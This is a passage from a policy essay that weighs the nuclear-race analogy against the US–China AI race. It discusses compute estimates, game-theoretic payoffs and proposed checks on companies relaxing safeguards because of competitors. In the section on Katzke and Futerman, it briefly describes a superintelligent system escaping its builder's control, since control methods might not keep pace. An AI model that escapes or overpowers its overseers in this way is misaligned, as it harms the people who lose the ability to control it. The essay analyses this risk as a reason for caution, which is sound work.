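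Amodei also did not lower his estimate of *H*, the earlier formula's term for the harm of an authoritarian state building the technology first. He raised his estimate of *R*, the harm that building adds, and argued that it depends on speed, which gave him a reason to build more slowly. Trump agreed with him about China but thought the added risk was small, so he saw no reason to slow down.

In the November essay, Amodei said Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That decision would depend on what he had learned about AI, whatever China was doing, whereas Rotblat left Los Alamos because of what he had learned about Germany.

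## How far the nuclear record applies to AI

AI differs from the bomb in that it has uses throughout the economy, private companies develop most of it, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and finds that critics often raise these differences. She thinks the comparison is still useful, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. This approach suits the race argument, because each of its premises may be stronger or weaker for AI than for the bomb.

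### Belfield's warning

Haydn Belfield wrote *Are you really in a race?* in 2022, partly for AI researchers who know little history. He argues that able and well-meaning Americans called for a sprint against a totalitarian rival in the 1940s and again in the late 1950s, and that both times the rival turned out not to be sprinting. By "sprint" he means a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He estimates that the missile scare of the late 1950s brought forward the build-up of ICBMs by around five years.

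Belfield feared that the same kind of people would one day believe in an "AGI gap", meaning at least a one in ten chance that a careless or malicious opponent, most likely China, would build AGI first. They would then support an American sprint costing about $84 billion a year. If China was not racing, they would only have sped up the development of a dangerous technology.

The long hours, shared secrets and sense of mission that Ellsberg described at RAND reminded Belfield uncomfortably of the circles in which people worry about AI. He advises them to check whether a rival really is sprinting to build AI, to be careful when someone insists on secrecy, and to remember that a sprint cannot succeed without scientists. He suggests looking for evidence about a rival in government spending, the location of computing power, and whether leading researchers stop publishing.

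Fortune (2026) reports that private investment in AI during 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The American figure is more than three times the cost of the sprint Belfield imagined, though it covers all AI companies, not only those trying to build AGI. The Chinese figure excludes government money, which may be large. If spending on this scale counts as a sprint, American investors began one without waiting for proof that China had done so.

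### Hindsight and selected cases

Two readers, Christian and Stefan, raised the main objections in comments on the essay. Christian thought the essay suffered from hindsight because it did not ask what would have happened if the fears had been correct. He argued that a government that is very uncertain about an adversary should weigh the possible outcomes, which in 1942 included a Nazi monopoly on the bomb.

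Belfield largely agreed. He had already written that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante", and he accepted that the decisions of 1939 to 1942 and of 1957 to 1959 were defensible. But he added that accurate information would have been valuable at the time, and that the build-up continued even after the information arrived. This version of his argument is better because it focuses on whether anyone was looking for the information and whether it could have changed the plan, and no longer depends on blaming people for what they could not know.

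Stefan objected that both main cases support the same conclusion, while the essay mentions underestimates of an enemy only in passing. Belfield conceded that he had not defined a full set of cases and had relied mainly on two books. He wanted readers to remember that a mistaken sprint had happened, and did not claim that it was the usual outcome. He suspected that overestimates are more common, because governments are fearful and armed services can win money by exaggerating a threat. The American estimates of the 1950s and 1960s contain large errors in both directions, so no one can use his two cases to judge how likely it is that current fears of China are exaggerated.

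### Is there a rival, and how close is it?

In 1942 the Allies did not know whether Germany had a bomb programme at all. China is known to have advanced AI, because Chinese companies release their models and anyone can test them. A company may be keeping a better model to itself, or may have trained the public one to do well on familiar tests. But outside users can still confirm that a model can write working software by giving it tasks of their own.

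The size of the American lead over China is less certain. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cites a 2026 Stanford report in which Anthropic's best model led its Chinese counterpart by only 2.7 per cent. In July Duncan wrote in *The Washington Post* that American companies had seemed comfortably ahead for months, until a wave of Chinese releases narrowed the gap. A lead in test scores does not convert directly into a lead in months. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that measurements of AI ability are imprecise and often wrong. Even so, public models make it hard to repeat an error as large as the missile gap.

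China's intentions are much harder to test. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, that researchers still moved between countries, and that anyone could download many of the best models. R. V. Jones reasoned similarly in 1942, when he saw German physicists publishing their work on fission.

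Some scholars think talk of an AI race with China comes mainly from the United States. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, calls the idea of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". At a Brookings discussion, Kyle Chan said that talk of a race oversimplifies the relationship between the two countries, and David Edelman said that in the United States it looked to him more like "a rationalization of policy".

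This evidence is good, but it covers only what China does in public and would not reveal a secret project that began last month. China might also reach dangerous AI without any decision to race, because a Chinese company can build frontier AI to win customers, whereas a German firm could not have built an atomic bomb to sell. The premise that the rival is building the technology is therefore true of China if it means very capable AI, but unproven if it means superintelligence for domination. People who fear a Chinese victory usually have domination in mind, so they still need to show either that the government wants domination or that it would take over what its companies had built.

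### Would a slowdown forfeit the lead?

In a *Washington Post* column, *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) argues that falling behind in AI would be worse than falling behind in missiles. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, he writes, the United States could have caught up by speeding up production. He quotes Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril, as saying that a country behind in AI may find it "impossible" ever to catch up, because better AI helps to build better AI and so the leader keeps improving faster.

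This description understates how worried American planners were in the late 1950s, when they feared that a gap of a year or two would be long enough for a disarming attack. But Brose is describing something new, because AI could help to design its successors, which hydrogen bombs did not do.

Suppose two countries have the same methods and the same amount of computing power, but one is six months behind. However quickly AI comes to improve itself, the second country reaches each level six months after the first, so it never catches up, as Brose says, but the delay doesn't grow either. The difference in ability may still become enormous, and the leader might use it to disarm the other country or shut down its work. The second country therefore loses permanently only if the leader does something decisive in those six months.

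Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead in AI would be enough to dominate a rival. If AI capability were measured in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A country that is behind can also steal the leader's models, train its own on their outputs, or sabotage the leader's data centres. They admit that better security might prevent this. The Manhattan Project is not encouraging on that point. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from it that even with security like that of Los Alamos, ideas about AI would leak and rivals would stay close behind, so a leader should not leave its safety research until the end.

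### The nine-to-one estimate

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that people who worry about losing the lead are focusing on the wrong lead. Parrack estimates the American advantage at a few months in research but about nine to one in compute. Under the pacing Parrack describes, companies might cap the compute they use for frontier research while people continued to use AI as before.

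The first part of the calculation concerns the speed of research. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. It can run more experiments at once and employ more AI systems as researchers, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack therefore estimates that 3.5 times the compute gives only about 1.9 times the speed, when both sides' AI is equally capable. (The square root of 3.5 is 1.87, so the estimate behaves roughly like a square-root rule.) An American laboratory could match its Chinese counterpart with

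1 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 29%

of its compute, and spend the rest on safety, security or serving customers.

The second part concerns how much AI each country can use. Let China have 1 unit of compute and the United States 9. If China spends half a unit on research, it has half a unit left to run AI in its economy and armed forces. If the United States spends the same half unit on research, it has 8.5 left, and

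8.5 ÷ 0.5 = 17.

Even if both countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about 17 times as many AI workers as China. Parrack argues that this would allow several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker.

The ratio of 17 holds only if the United States has to match Chinese research just once, but American companies compete and don't share their results. If four of them each used half a unit to match it, 7 units would be left and the ratio would be 14, which is still very large. The split among companies affects the estimate of research speed more. If the four companies have 2.25 units each and China pools its whole unit in one project, each American company has 2.25 times as much as China, and its research is only 1.5 times as fast under the square-root rule. Parrack lists pooling among the objections to the argument, along with the failure of export controls.

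The reports from Stanford and *The Washington Post* describe the American lead as shrinking, though it should be growing if American laboratories can do research nearly twice as fast. Copying is one possible explanation. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal models or train on their outputs, and wants to use the time gained by pacing to improve security. If China does depend heavily on copying, an American slowdown would also slow China to some extent.

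Factors other than compute also matter. Fortune quotes Mohit Kumar, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, who thinks China is winning partly because it uses AI more widely and has an advantage in generating power. The number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. Rendall and colleagues point out that the American government has also loosened its export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

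Parrack also argues that pacing may not slow development much, because safety failures have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months through pauses and a cancelled release. That seems plausible for a modest slowdown. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) is more cautious about a long one, saying that the United States would need to get serious about ensuring that China shows restraint too. Given the compute estimate, a few months of caution seem unlikely to lose everything, but the estimate gives much less support to stopping alone for years.

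### Who is harmed if the builder errs

Most accidents in the Manhattan Project would have harmed only people nearby. The exception was igniting the atmosphere, a fear the physicists could reduce with a calculation about heat. No one has an equivalent calculation for AI. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, finds little scientific agreement even on how hard it would be to make very powerful AI behave as its builders intend.

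In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) try to refute the race argument on its own terms. They grant that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They derive three dangers from these assumptions.

- War could come first. A decisive advantage would have to overcome nuclear retaliation, so a rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before the work was finished.
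- If there was no war, the builder might lose control. A system that can defeat the armed forces of a great power can also defeat the country that made it. It would also have to improve too quickly for rivals to keep up, and methods of controlling it might not keep up either.
- If the builder kept control, a few people would hold that power. The company or officials in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which is a strange way to defend democracy.

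Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the builder to avoid risking war. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing. The builder might hide its progress, though enormous data centres make that difficult. Or the rival might expect to win, in which case the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety.

Brose's claim about unrecoverable leads has the same problem. Faster self-improvement makes a lead in AI more valuable, but it also leaves less time to check that the next system is safe.

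Rendall and colleagues also describe three dangers: losing the race, starting a war and losing control. They are less sure that a government would attack, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them bombing a nuclear-armed country over research that looks harmless. They think a race could still make war more likely by giving the two sides different ideas of who is stronger, or by making a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, since a large share of advanced chips are made there. This is a more realistic picture of governments, but leaders who do not believe in superintelligence are also unlikely to give up much to prevent it.

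The earlier inequality needs a small change to cover a disaster that would harm the winner too. Let *G* be the expected gain from beating the rival, *q* the extra chance of disaster that haste creates, and *D* the cost of the disaster. Racing is worthwhile only if

*G* > *q* × *D*.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Beating the rival is worth 20, haste adds a 0.1 chance of disaster, and the disaster would cost 300. The expected loss is

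0.1 × 300 = 30,

so racing is the worse choice. It becomes worthwhile only if haste adds less than a 0.067 chance of disaster. *D* is three times the 100 used earlier for a German monopoly because everyone would suffer from uncontrolled AI, including the people who built it.

A supporter of racing can answer that the rival's haste would create most of the danger anyway. If American haste adds only 0.03 to a risk that China is already creating, the expected loss is 9 and racing is worth it. Katzke and Futerman give a similar example. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its own superintelligence would escape control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control of its own. A government that cares only about its own survival will build. If an agreement could lower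 the chance of China building one to 5 per cent, the same government would hold back.

Supporters also argue that speed helps safety, since researchers learn most from the most advanced systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if racing doubles the pace, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next one replaces it. They add that tests for dangerous abilities are of little use if competition keeps a company from stopping when a model fails them.

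### Whether the rival would hold back too

Much of the scholarly dispute is over what each country would prefer if it knew what the other would do. The table gives one country's payoff in each situation. Higher payoffs are better, and their ranking matters more than their exact values.

| View | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe them | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
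| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row a country does better by racing whatever the other does, because 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and promises are worth little in it. The last row is a trust dilemma, where a country wants to race only if the other one does. If *t* is the chance that the other holds back, restraint is better when

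10*t* > 2*t* + (1 − *t*),

which means when *t* is above one in nine. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that on their numbers racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in the narrow sense that racing and restraint are equally good against a rival that is certain to hold back. If there is any fixed chance that the rival races, racing is better. Their case therefore depends on their further claim that racing makes the other side more likely to race. Suppose American restraint would leave a 20 per cent chance that China races, and American racing would raise it to 90 per cent. Restraint is then worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and racing is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2.

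So the answer depends on how China would react and on how dangerous both governments think AI is. A president who thinks the risks are exaggerated is in the game described in the first row, even if scholars disagree. Katzke and Futerman also expected a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, which would help inspectors, but that is doubtful when companies develop their most advanced models as commercial products. They concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make an agreement harder to enforce.

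### What knowing a rival's progress does

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*) shows that Belfield's advice to find out about the rival has an exception.

In their mathematical model, two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each starts with some research capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety takes effort away from the race, so a state's performance is its capability minus its safety. The state that performs better is more likely to win. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.9, the technology has a 90% chance of working and a 10% chance of causing a disaster for both states. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus a measure of the hostility between the two states if its rival wins safely.

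The model also has a term for how decisive a small lead is. In a decisive race the better performer nearly always wins, while in an indecisive one luck matters a great deal. The chance that the first state wins is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*m* × *d*)),

where *d* is its lead in performance and *m* is the decisiveness.

An example with invented values shows the temptation to cut safety. Two equally capable states both choose a safety level of 0.9, and each values its own safe victory at 1 and the other's at 0.5. Each has an expected payoff of 0.675. If one of them cuts its safety to 0.8 in a decisive race (*m* = 10), its chance of winning rises from 50 to 73 per cent and its expected payoff rises to about 0.71. If the other then makes the same cut, each has an expected payoff of 0.6, and the chance of disaster has doubled from 0.1 to 0.2. In an indecisive race (*m* = 1), the first cut would lower the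 expected payoff of the state making it to about 0.63, so a sensible state would not make it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which states know each other's capabilities with races in which each knows only its own. When states know each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, but those that are close cut safety drastically to win. On balance, knowing each other's capabilities makes the race safer, except when the race is very decisive.

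That exception is a concern for AI because the leading American and Chinese AI systems are close, the results are public, and people like Thiessen believe that a small lead would decide everything. If they are right, better information about China could encourage both sides to take more risks, but it should help if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that a small lead is worth little. The model cannot be used to determine which view is right, because its users have to assume how decisive a lead would be. It also leaves out a benefit of information that mattered in 1944, when information about Germany showed that it was not in the race at all.

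A long lead can also be dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which analyses a related model, finds that a moderately hostile state that is behind will use a risky technology only if it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Stafford and others in which a larger gap raises the risk when the two sides are very hostile. That result complicates Anthropic's argument that a lead of 12 to 24 months over China would make AI safer.

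### How releasing a model differs from building a bomb

Three differences make the race argument weaker as a reason to release a model than as a reason to build a weapon.

A company releases models again and again, so small increases in risk accumulate. Suppose three companies each release five models, and each release raises the existing risk by 5 per cent. Each company compares its model with what is already on the market and finds the increase too small to matter. After fifteen releases the risk is

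1.05^15 ≈ 2.08

times what it was at the start, although nobody has approved a doubling.

The second difference is that AI models are released commercially. The company receives the income from a more permissive model, while most of the harm would fall on other people. Groves and Stimson had reputations to protect, but they would not have lost customers if the bomb was delayed. A company can have a strong financial interest in believing that a competitor has made its safeguards pointless, even if the belief is sincere.

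Releasing an AI model also gives competitors a reason to release their own. Under a relative-risk argument, they judge the safety of their models by comparison with the one already released. A bomb in storage might frighten a rival into building one, but the rival did not use it as a standard for judging its own safety. A released model can also help competitors directly, since they can train on its outputs through ordinary access.

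OpenAI's rule that its safeguards must remain stronger than the competitor's limits this process. If two companies followed the rule and agreed on how to measure safeguards, the one with weaker safeguards could not weaken them further. But companies have no common scale, so each may honestly think the other is more careless, much as each government in a security dilemma thinks the other is the aggressor.

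The release of an AI model is easier to control than a bomb programme in one respect, because a company that runs the model on its own computers can remove safeguards one day and restore them the next. It cannot restore them once it has published the model for anyone to download, so any exception based on relative risk should exclude models released that way.

### Four checks to state in advance

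A company that cites a competitor's behaviour is asking for an exception to its own safety rules. It could specify four things beforehand, each for a reason found in the nuclear record: which rival would justify the exception, what evidence the company would need, what would end the exception and who would review it.

A company that cites a rival to justify its own work should name a particular model that people can use now, because "China" or "our competitors" is too vague to test. The Manhattan Project began as an answer to Germany and continued with Japan and the Soviet Union in mind, and nobody had to make the case for it again. If the developer of the named model withdraws it, the company should have to make a new case.

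The evidence should come from the same testers trying both models in the same way. Suppose they ask each model for help with a cyberattack 1,000 times. The rival's model helps in 400 attempts, and the company's model helps in 20 but would help in 60 with weaker safeguards. The company is then proposing 40 more failures per thousand attempts, and it has to explain why attackers would gain little from them. It should also add up every exception since a fixed date, so that fifteen small increases are judged by their total. A company should not be able to claim an exception if, like Bush in early 1942, it has taken no steps to find out about its rival.

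Hastings-Woodhouse suggests useful arrangements for this, although she proposes them for a possible government project to build AGI. She wants one unit to track what adversaries are doing, and a team to estimate risks separately from the people who manage them. Groves, by contrast, ran both the bomb project and the intelligence about its rival.

An exception also needs to expire, perhaps after 90 days, or earlier if the competitor fixes its model. The original safeguards would then return unless the company proved its case again. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes something similar for development, where a project would have to halt if it crossed a risk threshold and would need a new safety case to pass each checkpoint. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, continued unless someone stopped it, so Rotblat could only leave.

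The reviewer should be able to block a release and should have no stake in it, unlike the Air Force, which had a stake in high estimates of Soviet missiles. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a board of technical experts whose decisions Congress would make binding. The evaluators whom Amodei wants inside AI companies could check the evidence but would need further authority to block a release. OpenAI's clause on competitors has no end date and no outside reviewer who could block a release.

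Companies could object that naming a badly protected model tells attackers where to find it. Companies could instead give the details privately to the reviewer and the model's developer and publish them later, as security researchers often do. The developer might then fix the model, and the company would no longer need the exception.
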